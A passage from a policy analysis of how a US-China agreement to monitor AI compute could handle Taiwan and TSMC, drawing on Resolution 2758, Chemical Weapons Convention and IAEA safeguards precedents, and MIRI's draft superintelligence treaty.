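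Washington and Taipei read the resolution more narrowly, as deciding which government holds China's seat but not Taiwan's status. American officials have argued that it neither endorses Beijing's one-China principle nor stops other countries from dealing with Taiwan. Taipei adds that it gave the PRC no right to represent Taiwan's people. When the UN Secretariat wrote in 2007 that it considered Taiwan part of the PRC for all purposes, Washington reportedly objected in private.

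Beijing's best evidence is the history of the 1971 vote on UN General Assembly Resolution 2758. At the time, the governments in Beijing and Taipei each claimed to represent all of China, including Taiwan. The United States had drafted a rival resolution that would have given each a seat, but the Assembly adopted 2758 and never voted on the American draft. This shows that most members rejected two Chinese seats, but not that they decided who owned Taiwan, and the Assembly has no general power to award territory. The text of 2758 better fits the narrower reading that it settled only who represents China at the UN.

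Beijing has nevertheless been gaining diplomatic support. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan*, a chapter in a report to the US Congress, counts 119 countries that had signed statements endorsing the one-China principle by January 2025, up from 51 two years earlier. This matters for the choice of inspectors, because a UN body would bring Resolution 2758 and the UN's label for the island, "Taiwan, Province of China", into the agreement. A new organisation created by Washington and Beijing would not have to follow either.

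### What Beijing objects to, and what it lets pass

The January 2026 trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan shows how Beijing applies the doctrine. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*, Washington cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American chip production, and Taipei promised to guarantee another $250 billion in credit for them.

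Asked for China's view the day after the signing, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China firmly opposed "any agreement with sovereign connotations and an official nature" between Taiwan and countries that have diplomatic relations with Beijing. He was also asked about a Japanese politician's meeting with Lai, and said that there was no such thing as a "president" of Taiwan and that Beijing opposed official contacts of any form. Both answers appear in the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2026*.

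Guo did not say what makes an agreement official. Judging by its practice, Beijing objects to state names and titles, signatures by ministers, and a form that presents the two sides as equals under international law. Washington had tried to avoid these by having AIT and TECRO sign. Beijing objected anyway, so an inspection agreement in the same form would draw the same protest.

The Taiwan Affairs Office attacked the economics of the deal. Before the signing, one of its spokespeople, answering a question about TSMC turning into "U.S. TSMC", called the deal "economic plunder" (translation by Taiwan Security Monitor). On 21 January, Peng added the investment and the credit together to get $500 billion, put that at about 80% of Taiwan's foreign exchange reserves, and said that moving 40% of chip capacity to the United States would turn the "technology island" into a "hollow island". Beijing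 could attack a compute agreement in a similar way. If American officials inspected TSMC's books, Beijing could tell the Taiwanese public that Washington was stripping the island of its secrets, even if Beijing had asked for the count.

Neither office announced a penalty in these statements. Beijing hosted Trump four months later, and in September Xi went to Washington, where the two sides reached a new trade arrangement. The January protest was therefore a formal objection, and Beijing did not let it damage a relationship it valued.

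Beijing also tolerates much ordinary business with Taiwan. The 1978 communiqué with Washington, which the white paper quotes, allows "cultural, commercial, and other unofficial relations" between the American and Taiwanese peoples. The mainland's trade with Taiwan grew from $46 million in 1978 to $328 billion in 2021. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as "Chinese Taipei", and neither body limits membership to sovereign states.

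Beijing has sometimes allowed formal agreements too. In 2013 New Zealand and Singapore, which both have diplomatic relations with Beijing, each signed a trade agreement with Taiwan through representative offices, much as the United States and Taiwan do through AIT and TECRO. Taiwan's president at the time, Ma Ying-jeou, accepted the 1992 Consensus. The form of the document was similar in 2013 and 2026, so Beijing's response seems to depend at least as much on who governs in Taipei, and on whether the partner is the United States, as on the document's form.

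A technical arrangement would be easier for Beijing to ignore than a political one. If TSMC's engineers answered an auditor's questions under a commercial contract, the arrangement would resemble the factory audits that customers already carry out. The arrangement would look like the official dealings that Guo described if the auditor had immunity, a right of entry and an agreement approved by Taiwan's legislature, most of which reliable inspection needs.

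### What Xi asked for in September 2026

Xi raised Taiwan with Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said he hoped the American side would "adhere to the correct position of opposing 'Taiwan independence'" and act cautiously on Taiwan. He presented this as the foundation for strategic cooperation between the two countries. The verb "adhere" implies that Washington already opposes independence, but its stated position is only that it does not support independence.

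Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi summit in Washington begins with great fanfare but low expectations* (2026) reported the same request, citing the Xinhua readout, and said Xi had also been expected to press for a halt to arms sales. The Chinese account of his remarks on Taiwan does not mention arms. Gan and Jiang's Bloomberg report, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*, described the request as Xi's first public call for Trump to change the American position, though China had reportedly asked in private in 2025. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official for China and Taiwan, told Bloomberg that "opposing" implies actively working to contain forces that Beijing regards as pro-independence.

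Beijing has taken this wording seriously before. In February 2025 the State Department removed the phrase "does not support Taiwan independence" from a fact sheet. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that China held unannounced military exercises near Taiwan on 17 March, and that its Foreign Ministry later presented them as punishment for the change.

Trump does not appear to have granted the request. The American ambassador in Beijing said the next day that policy had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026), and Taiwan's deputy foreign minister took the same view (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). If Washington did switch to "oppose", Beijing could argue against any inspection agreement between AIT and TECRO by calling it a step towards the independence that Washington had promised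 to oppose.

At the same meeting, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent its misuse. The Chinese account does not connect these remarks with Taiwan or chips, but it makes American restraint on Taiwan a condition of strategic cooperation in general, which would include a compute agreement.

### Beijing's options in a negotiation

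Beijing has published no position on how a compute agreement should treat Taiwan. Its doctrine and past practice suggest five approaches, which it could combine.

**Beijing could claim that its own signature covers Taiwan.** Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty normally binds each party for its entire territory, so Beijing could sign a text that never mentioned Taiwan and then declare that "China" included it. It has made similar declarations before, as in 2001, when it ratified the UN covenant on economic and social rights and declared the ROC's earlier signature null and void. Such a declaration takes almost no effort and puts the claim on record again. Washington could answer with its own declaration, and Taipei would say that the PRC's signature did not bind it.

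Taken literally, though, the claim would create problems for Beijing. In a reciprocal agreement, each side inspects the other's territory. If Hsinchu were Chinese territory, American inspectors would have the right to visit TSMC's factories there, and Beijing would have to declare how many chips TSMC made and explain any missing ones. If the agreement capped production by territory, China's allowance would have to cover TSMC's output, even though TSMC's best AI chips go to American companies.

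A government can keep a territorial claim without these duties, as Cyprus does. The whole island joined the European Union in 2004, but a protocol suspended EU law in the north, where the Cypriot government has no effective control. Beijing could ask for a similar clause, but it would then have to acknowledge in writing that it does not control Taiwan, which would be uncomfortable even though everyone knows it.

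If Beijing insisted on the label "Taiwan, China" and Washington agreed, Beijing would gain an American signature under its own description of the island, which it could quote in every later dispute. Washington would be endorsing a claim it has only acknowledged until now. Taipei could hardly accept this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reports that in an April 2025 survey for Taiwan's government, 80.6% of respondents opposed the one-China principle and 82.5% rejected the statement that Taiwan is part of China's territory and has never been a country. The government had an interest in the result, but the margins are wide. "Chinese Taipei" is a possible compromise, since Taiwan already competes at the Olympics under that name and it can mean different things to different readers.

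**Requiring requests for access to go through Beijing** would be worth more to the Chinese government than a label, because the inspecting body would defer to it with every request. The World Health Organization has handled some of its contacts with Taiwan in a similar way. Beijing could also delay or refuse a visit. The idea follows its plans for Taiwan after unification, when, according to the white paper, international organisations could open offices on the island and conventions could apply there with the central government's approval. At present, though, a request sent to Beijing would still need an answer from Taipei, which would have good reason to ignore it. Washington would also find it hard to reconcile the procedure with its assurance that its position on Taiwan's sovereignty has not changed.

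If Beijing sent its own inspectors, it would see the wafer counts and yields directly and have officials at work on the island for the first time. Taipei would fear espionage. Inspectors abroad normally have diplomatic immunity, but if Chinese inspectors had it in Taiwan, their status would imply that the island was a foreign country rather than a Chinese province. Without it, a Taiwanese court could try them under the National Security Act. Washington might accept Chinese inspectors if Taipei did, though it would worry that they would learn about American chip designs.

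A compute agreement could leave Taiwan out of its text, which would give Beijing no new recognition but would not require it to concede anything. Both governments are used to this. After the September summit, the White House fact sheet omitted Taiwan while the Chinese readout included it, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Washington could promise to supply production figures for chips that American companies order, wherever they are made, and then arrange access with Taipei separately. Beijing would protest against the separate arrangement, as it did in January, but would still use the figures. Taipei could accept this if Washington consulted it first.

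Silence, together with a Chinese declaration about territory, looks the most likely of these outcomes, because none of the three governments would have to abandon a stated position. It would still require more restraint from Beijing than the trade agreement did, because Beijing could denounce that agreement and then ignore it, but would have to rely on an inspection arrangement year after year. Taipei would point to that reliance as tacit acceptance.

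Whichever approach Beijing chose, it could not get inspectors into TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. A promise that they may enter "all Chinese territory" would get them into the fabs that TSMC runs in Shanghai and Nanjing, which use older processes, but Taipei would still decide whether they could enter Taiwan. If Taipei refused, Washington could accuse Beijing of breaking the agreement, and Beijing would have to either accept the blame or admit that it has no authority in Taiwan. Beijing therefore has good reason not to make the promise.

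### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a case of exclusion

If the parties to an agreement cannot agree on how to describe Taiwan, they can leave it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention has done this since it came into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects chemical plants to check that they are not making the weapons the convention bans. Only states can join the convention. Taiwan has a large chemical industry but is not a party and receives no OPCW inspections.

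Hong Kong is an example of inclusion on Beijing's terms. Beijing's OPCW membership covers the city, which passed its own law in 2003 to let OPCW inspectors into its plants. This works because Beijing controls Hong Kong and can make companies there comply. Taipei would not accept inspection as part of the PRC, and Beijing has not agreed to any other basis.

The convention also restricts trade with outsiders, partly to give them a reason to join. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists:

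- **Schedule 1** covers chemical weapons themselves, such as sarin, and a few close precursors. Parties may transfer these only to other parties.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals that have some commercial uses but could readily go into weapons, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that also goes into inks and dyes. Since 2000, parties may trade these only with other parties, apart from some dilute mixtures.
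- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Parties may export these to a non-party if they obtain a certificate that states what the buyer will use them for.

One of the Schedule 3 chemicals is phosphorus oxychloride, which some chipmakers use to add phosphorus to silicon. Under the convention, the certificate should come from the "recipient State", so even trade in these chemicals raises the question of whether Taiwan is a state. Taipei has said that it supports the convention's aims, and it controls the listed chemicals under its own export rules. The trade limits still apply to Taiwan because these steps do not make it a party to the convention.

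The parties have been able to tolerate Taiwan's exclusion because many countries make these chemicals and few governments suspect Taipei of building chemical weapons. Neither condition would hold for AI chips. An agreement that left Taiwan's fabs uninspected would omit the place where most advanced AI chips are made.

The convention's trade restrictions can put pressure on Taiwan because Taiwan buys chemicals from the parties, but in a compute agreement the Americans would be buying from Taiwan. If the agreement copied the convention and banned trade in AI chips with non-parties, Nvidia and AMD would lose access to TSMC. China would lose much less, because American export controls already keep TSMC's best AI chips out of the country, and Beijing might propose such a clause for that reason. Washington would insist on an exemption for Taiwan, and the clause would then give Taipei no reason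 to admit inspectors.

### What Beijing would lose by keeping Taiwan out

Taiwan's absence from the Chemical Weapons Convention does Beijing almost no harm, but leaving Taiwan out of a compute agreement would hide much of the chip supply of China's main rival. Taiwanese companies earn about 60% of worldwide revenue from manufacturing chips that other firms design, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Beijing therefore has a practical reason to let someone count TSMC's chips, even under an arrangement it would publicly denounce.

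It is unclear how far that reason would move Beijing. Like Templeman, the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that chips are behind Beijing's claim, and points out that a government hoping to seize TSMC's capacity would hardly discourage its own companies from using it. If that is right, Beijing is unlikely to trade any part of its claim for production data. But the cross-strait agreements and the 2013 trade deals show that Beijing can accept awkward wording when it sees an advantage and trusts the government in Taipei, though it does not trust the current one.

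Beijing also has other ways to estimate the supply. TSMC publishes its revenue every month, Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, and researchers have used public information to estimate the world's stock of AI chips. Inspection would add a check against unreported chips. That check would matter little to Beijing under a loose agreement, but much more if China had accepted a strict limit on its own chips, because an undisclosed American stockpile could then leave China permanently behind.

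## Third-party inspectors and the nuclear safeguards precedent

The United States and China could have a third party count TSMC's chips. Taiwan has long experience with third-party inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has inspected Taiwan's reactors for decades, even though Taiwan lost its place in the agency in 1971.

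### What MIRI's draft proposes for Taiwan

MIRI, a non-profit in California, relies on this case in its draft agreement of November 2025. MIRI's researchers think AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity, and they want governments to stop anyone from building it until it can be made safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored buildings, and track new AI chips from the fab until they are installed.

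Scher and colleagues deal with Taiwan in two short paragraphs of commentary on Article III, which sets up the coalition's governing bodies. They propose non-party adherence, in which Taiwan would not sign the agreement but would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to routine inspections, challenge inspections or both. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a place where someone suspects a violation. They point to the three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, and write that "a similar arrangement could be worked out", but they do not say who would sign it.

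The commentary wrongly describes Taiwan as following the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without having signed it. The ROC signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970. In 1972, a Romanian diplomat in Vienna reported that IAEA officials still relied on that signature (Aninoiu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu*). Taiwan therefore entered the nuclear safeguards system as an ordinary member and stayed under inspection after losing its membership. It would have to enter a compute agreement from outside, when Beijing was already a party.

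### From American inspectors to the IAEA

On 18 July 1955 the United States and the ROC signed an agreement on the civil use of nuclear energy. Washington would supply equipment and materials, Taipei would use them only for peaceful purposes, and Washington could check that it did. American inspectors made the first checks on the island, according to *IAEA*, a web page by Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

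The IAEA opened in 1957, and the United States began handing over to it the inspection of nuclear supplies sent to other countries. On 21 September 1964 the IAEA, the United States and the ROC signed an agreement under which the agency took over inspections of what the United States had supplied to the ROC.

Taiwan then arranged to buy a research reactor from Canada, and the reactor needed its own safeguards agreement. That agreement, published in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (1969, INFCIRC/133), has only two parties, the agency and the ROC. It covers the reactor, its fuel, its heavy water and any plutonium it produces. Taipei promised to use none of these for a military purpose. The agreement lasts until the agency has ended safeguards on everything in the agreement's main list. Canada did not sign, but it could tell the agency what it had shipped so that the agency could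 compare this with Taipei's reports.

The fourth agreement is what diplomats now usually mean by "the trilateral agreement". The three parties to the 1964 agreement signed it in Vienna on 6 December 1971, and the agency published it in March 1972 as INFCIRC/158. It replaced the 1964 agreement, which had transferred inspections from the United States to the agency. It kept everything already under inspection subject to inspection and applied the fuller set of safeguards rules that the agency had adopted between 1965 and 1968. Taiwan's regulator dates the trilateral agreement to 1964, treating the two agreements as one.

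Several terms in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) would be useful to anyone drafting an arrangement for chips. Inspection followed the equipment, so if Taiwan put uranium from another country into an American-supplied reactor, that uranium and the plutonium it produced also came under inspection. The United States suspended its own inspection rights without giving them up. If the agency could no longer carry out inspections, it would remove the items from its list, the American rights would resume, and the agency could give Washington its information about the items. Taipei had to grant the inspectors immunities and could take a dispute to arbitration.

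The agreement lasts as long as the American–Taiwanese nuclear cooperation agreement, defined as the 1955 text "or a new superseding agreement". Any party can leave on six months' notice, but plutonium already produced stays under inspection until the agency releases it.

### How the inspections outlasted Taiwan's seat

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the transfer agreement in February, but the agency's director general, Sigvard Eklund, did not sign it until six weeks after the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which removed Taipei from the UN and its related organisations. The ROC signed as a member, but three days later, on 9 December, the Board adopted a Romanian resolution giving China's place to the PRC.

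Romania wanted the inspections to stop, and its embassy's telegrams home are the fullest account of what followed. They are second-hand and partisan, but they make the IAEA's reasoning clear. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Director Virgil Constantinescu* (1972) reports the agency's lawyers' view that agreements signed before the December resolution stayed valid unless the Board decided otherwise, and that the resolution did not forbid inspections. The Romanians believed that the agency had published the transfer agreement under American pressure, and had waited until after the Board's February meeting so that nobody could debate it there. If no government then objected, the agency would take this as permission.

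In April 1972, Aninoiu reported that the agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details. Eklund hoped to go to Beijing himself. By September, another Romanian diplomat recorded, Eklund had decided that his staff would have to inspect unless the Board or the agency's General Conference cancelled the agreements that autumn (Popescu (1972), in *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*).

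The International Atomic Energy Agency scheduled a visit to Taiwan's Canadian-supplied reactor for 23–25 October 1972, mainly at Canada's request, and put an American official in charge, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (1972). Canada had recognised Beijing two years earlier and tried to win its tacit approval by arguing that the inspections made China safer too. Beijing refused, and a Chinese diplomat told the Romanians that his government accepted no contact of any kind between the agency and Taiwan (Aninoiu).

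Beijing did not follow up on the refusal. Romania considered the October visit a violation of its resolution but advised against raising it at the Board, because Beijing seemed to have lost interest in the agency. According to a telegram of 29 November in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, agency officials doubted whether ending the inspections would bring China into the agency.

The inspections continued by default because stopping them required a vote, which no government forced, and the government most opposed to them could not vote. A compute agreement would start with no inspections in Taiwan and could not begin without China, so the default would instead favour Beijing.

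### What the inspectors found and what Washington stopped

Taiwan had a secret weapons programme throughout these events. It began in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, at a research institute with close ties to the military. The Canadian reactor was the same type as the one that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Once running, it could produce as much as 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to the 29 November telegram. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

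The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) describes how the agency discovered Taiwan's attempts to produce weapons-grade plutonium and enrich uranium. In September 1976 Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised Washington that Taiwan would not build reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. The following year inspectors caught Taiwan trying to use spent fuel from the Canadian reactor outside the facility, in breach of safeguards.

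American officials under Presidents Ford and Carter then put heavy pressure on Taipei, which the agency could not do. The Taipei Times reports that the Taiwanese government abandoned its plans, though with some setbacks. In *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2007) stresses how hard Taiwan resisted, even though it was a dependent ally, and how long it kept Washington uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) drew a discouraging lesson from the same documents while Western governments were trying to dissuade Iran.

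Taiwan continued to work towards a bomb in the 1980s despite the 1976 promise. The decisive evidence came from Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the research institute who had been informing the CIA. After he left for the United States in January 1988, Washington quickly made Taiwan shut down the Canadian reactor and end the programme. Defense One's *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020), an opinion piece by Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, estimates that Taiwan was then one to two years from having nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) credits the United States and the IAEA together with creating "a powerful set of constraints".

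The agency's main formal remedy was for its Board to report a violation to the UN Security Council, which was awkward in Taiwan's case because Beijing held China's permanent seat there. Washington had a more direct remedy. American companies had designed Taiwan's power reactors, the United States supplied their enriched uranium, and by the mid-1980s nuclear power produced roughly half of the island's electricity. Taiwan also depended on the United States for its defence, so if Taipei defied Washington, it risked losing both its reactor fuel and American protection.

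The United States has comparable leverage over TSMC through the equipment and software in its fabs, and the principle that inspection follows the equipment would suit chips well. Washington could require, as a condition of export, that TSMC let inspectors count any AI chip made with an American machine. Enforcing the condition would be much harder than it was in 1977, because cutting off TSMC would also leave Nvidia without chips, whereas cutting off Taiwan's nuclear fuel would have caused blackouts in Taipei with little effect on the United States.

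### How the arrangement works today

Taiwan has since accepted more inspection than its old agreements require. In 1998 its regulator and the IAEA exchanged letters applying the measures of the Additional Protocol, which the agency had adopted the year before to strengthen its search for undeclared nuclear work. The protocol lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared reactors, take environmental samples, and ask about research and manufacturing. China's own version took effect only in March 2002, according to the IAEA. Taiwan also accepts unannounced inspections, and since 1995 its regulator has kept a nuclear expert at Taiwan's unofficial office in Vienna to deal with the agency (Nuclear Safety Commission).

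The 1998 letters are perhaps the most useful part of the precedent. Beijing had been a member of the IAEA for 14 years by then, but the agency still widened its access in Taiwan through an exchange of letters between its staff and a technical regulator. There was no new treaty for anyone to contest, although the letters did add to an existing agreement.

When Washington withdrew recognition in 1979, the Taiwan Relations Act kept its existing agreements with Taipei in force. They included a 1972 nuclear cooperation agreement, which had replaced one from 1955 and was due to expire in 2014. In December 2013, AIT and TECRO signed a successor in which the Taiwanese side gave up enrichment and reprocessing, making Chiang's promise a written obligation. The transfer agreement lasts as long as any "superseding" cooperation agreement, so the IAEA could apparently continue its inspections without signing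 anything new with Taipei.

The IAEA handles the question of Taiwan's name mostly by keeping it out of the main text. Its 2025 safeguards report counts the states in each category and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote, with a disclaimer that the names used imply no opinion by the agency (IAEA). Its website still lists the 1969 agreement under the title its parties gave it, which includes "Republic of China" (IAEA). Agency documents have described relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental, even though the inspections are based on agreements that a government signed. Taiwan's regulator calls the arrangement a trilateral agreement among Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA (Nuclear Safety Commission).

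The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes only brief findings about Taiwan. According to Defense One, the agency has concluded every year since 2006 that all of Taiwan's nuclear material and activities are peaceful. This is its highest finding because it covers undeclared activities as well as declared ones. The agency shares the conclusion with China and its other members but keeps the underlying plant-level data confidential.

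### Beijing's seat on the Executive Council

When China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, it inherited an arrangement that was more than a decade old. It could complain about the label but had no part in designing the inspections. Under MIRI's draft, China would help design the TSMC inspections and then hold a veto over how they were run.

Scher and colleagues propose two bodies for the coalition. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and the PRC, sets policy, approves the budget and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body runs the monitoring under a director-general whom the Council appoints for four years. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and challenge inspections need the consent of both members.

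Requiring consensus would protect Taiwan in one respect, because Beijing could not send a challenge team to Hsinchu unless Washington agreed. But Washington could also refuse when Beijing most wanted an inspection, such as when it suspected TSMC of making undeclared chips for American companies. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist on permanent monitoring inside the fabs, which would not need fresh consent each time.

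As a non-party, Taiwan would also lack protections that the draft gives to parties. Both "the Party being inspected" and the party that asked for the inspection must approve the members of a challenge team, and each party's territory can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Taiwan would have neither the veto nor the cap unless a separate arrangement provided them. Even the INF basing countries, which were not parties to that treaty, could object to individual inspectors. The draft also requires "the nation in which the site is present" to open the site within 24 hours. Washington would take this to mean that inspectors should ask Taipei, but Beijing would say that the nation is China.

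Someone would have to sign for the inspectors' side. In 1971 Eklund could sign alongside an ROC representative, but a director-general who owed the job partly to Beijing would be very unlikely to do the same, and Beijing could veto the document if he tried. Beijing would probably accept no more than an exchange of letters between the technical body and a Taiwanese ministry, modeled on the one in 1998.

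Taipei and TSMC might object most to the rule on sharing information. Under Article X, the technical body gives the United States and the PRC everything it receives or produces and "does not filter or withhold information". The same article also requires challenge inspectors to pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, which is hard to reconcile with full disclosure. Full disclosure would give Chinese intelligence TSMC's yields and Nvidia's orders, whereas under a rule like the IAEA's, Beijing would learn only whether the totals matched. Any arrangement for Taiwan would need its own clause limiting reports to agreed totals and unexplained gaps. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as a say in choosing the methods and the right to have an outside expert recheck a disputed figure.

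The nuclear inspectors' schedule would not work for chip fabs either. After visiting in October 1972, the agency planned its next inspection for around mid-1973. That gap was tolerable because a research reactor takes months to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which their ban begins. Finishing the run in a month would take 384 H100s, or eight wafers' worth if each wafer yields 48 working processors, as in the earlier example of a fab running at 80%.

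A cheater would still need memory for those processors and a packaging line to join them, and the draft would have inspectors monitor both. But to notice eight missing wafers among the thousands in a fab, inspectors would have to be there all the time or rely on cameras and sealed records. Taiwan has never given the IAEA that much access to a private company.

### The written exception that TSMC would need

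Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft restricts trade with countries that stay outside, which conflicts with its plan for Taiwan. Under Article I, only parties may own AI chips, or factories capable of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". Taiwan would still be a non-party even if it followed every rule and admitted every inspector. Read literally, the agreement would bar ASML from selling TSMC any more lithography machines.

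Beijing could argue that its signature covers TSMC, so no exception is needed. Washington could not accept that reading, so the agreement would have to settle the matter another way.

The nuclear safeguards agreements attach inspection to a list of named reactors, equipment and materials. A compute agreement could likewise list TSMC's fabs and the main packaging plants by name and address, and treat them like facilities in a state that is party to the agreement for as long as inspectors had the agreed access. The list would not have to include the country the buildings were in. It would need regular additions because TSMC keeps building. The Taiwanese firms that assemble servers would also need permission to hold chips.

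Even with such an exception, Beijing could block every new machine TSMC wanted to install if the draft's rule on equipment sales applied to the company. Sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Beijing could delay shipments because of an arms sale or a visit by Taiwan's president to the United States. Washington would have the same power over equipment for Chinese fabs, so the two governments might restrain each other, but Taipei would have no veto to bargain with. Accepting the arrangement would be reckless unless at least replacement machines and spare parts were exempt.

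Beijing would have to agree to all of this when the agreement was negotiated, because adding it later would require consensus. An exception that expired every few years would let Beijing bargain again at each renewal. An exception that continued unless inspectors reported losing access would be safer for Taipei.

### Who the inspectors could be

"Third party" can mean several different kinds of inspector. The first two rows of the table describe the IAEA's practice in Taiwan and MIRI's draft text. The other two rows describe the most natural version of each idea, but no government has proposed them.

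| Inspectors | Who appoints them | Who can veto them | Who receives the findings | Could PRC nationals serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA staff in Taiwan | The IAEA's director general | Taipei, one person at a time; repeated refusals go to the Board | The agency keeps the data; members see its conclusions | Yes, if Taipei does not object |
| MIRI's technical body | A director-general chosen by the US and the PRC | Both governments; not Taipei, as drafted | The US and the PRC, in full | Yes |
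| Nationals of neutral states | Governments on a list that Washington and Beijing agree | Washington and Beijing over the list; Taipei over individuals, if it can negotiate this | A joint commission, which reports totals | No |
| Private auditors | Whoever signs the contract, perhaps TSMC or the technical body | The client, and Taipei through permits | The client, and anyone else named in the contract | Only if the contract allows it and Taipei issues permits |

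**An international agency** has the best claim to authority, and its staff can build expertise over years. But it would employ people from its member states, including China. IAEA rules let a government reject a proposed inspector, but if the government rejects so many that inspections suffer, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors. Taipei would want to reject every PRC national. Beijing might tolerate this if the agreement also barred Americans from the teams in Taiwan, so that the rule did not single out Chinese citizens.

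The IAEA could not easily extend its inspections to chips, since its statute concerns nuclear energy. Taiwan is unlikely to become a full member of any new agency that inspects chips. Stricker, who wants Taiwan in the IAEA, concedes that the agency's statute refers to its members as "states" and that China's supporters would probably defeat an application.

The Korean armistice of 1953 is a discouraging precedent for neutral inspection. It limited both sides to replacing worn-out weapons piece for piece, and created a commission to count what came in through five ports in the North and five in the South. The US-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the Chinese and North Korean side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The two pairs often disagreed about what they had seen, and the UN Command complained that the North was bringing in aircraft by other routes. South Korea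 had never signed the armistice but had to host the inspectors, and crowds there demonstrated against the Poles and Czechs. In 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South.

The commission failed partly because each side picked its own neutrals. A list that both sides had to approve would largely avoid this problem, but it might be very short, because almost everyone who can read a fab's production records has worked for a chipmaker or one of its suppliers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have the expertise, but their companies compete with TSMC or sell to it, and all three are American partners. Singapore may come closest to combining expertise with neutrality. It has its own fabs, recognises Beijing, keeps good unofficial relations with Taipei, and in 2015 hosted the only meeting between the leaders of the two sides of the Taiwan Strait. A few dozen engineers from Singapore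 and Switzerland, with the United States and China paying for their training, might be acceptable to everyone. The Korean case suggests that Taipei should have a real say in choosing them.

**Private auditors** would raise the fewest questions about sovereignty, because one company can hire another without any government having to recognise Taiwan as a state. Deloitte's Taiwanese member firm already audits TSMC's accounts. An engineering firm could also audit TSMC's wafer production, under a contract that specified which figures could be shared outside the company.

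Governments have used private inspectors for international agreements before. In the 1990s the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and hired the Dutch firm Saybolt to measure the oil as tankers loaded it. In 2001 the tanker *Essex* twice took on extra oil after the inspectors had finished measuring, and this was discovered only because the captain reported it. The inspectors had no power to search or punish, and the Iraqi government could make their work difficult. Auditors in Hsinchu would be similarly weak because they would depend on TSMC's goodwill. Taipei might also suspect large audit firms of yielding to Beijing because they earn money in mainland China, while Beijing might suspect any firm whose main client was TSMC.

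The most workable arrangement would probably combine the three. The technical body would employ inspectors from an agreed list of third countries and send no American or Chinese nationals to Taiwan. It would work under letters exchanged with a Taiwanese ministry. A private firm would check the yield records and release only totals. Taipei could object to individual inspectors, and its officials would accompany every visit.

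Beijing could not send its own inspectors, so it would have to trust a chip count made by people it had approved. It accepts a similar limit at the IAEA, where it sees the agency's conclusion about Taiwan but not the data behind it. But the IAEA is checking whether Taiwan is building a bomb, which neither Beijing nor Washington wants it to do. Under a chip agreement, the undeclared chips might belong to the Americans, and Washington could use its veto to stop the inspectors from pursuing them.

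## American monitoring with results shared with China

The United States could inspect TSMC under an agreement with Taipei and pass the production totals to China. Washington would be Beijing's only counterparty in the compute agreement. No Chinese official would enter a fab, and Beijing and Taipei would not need to agree on a document.

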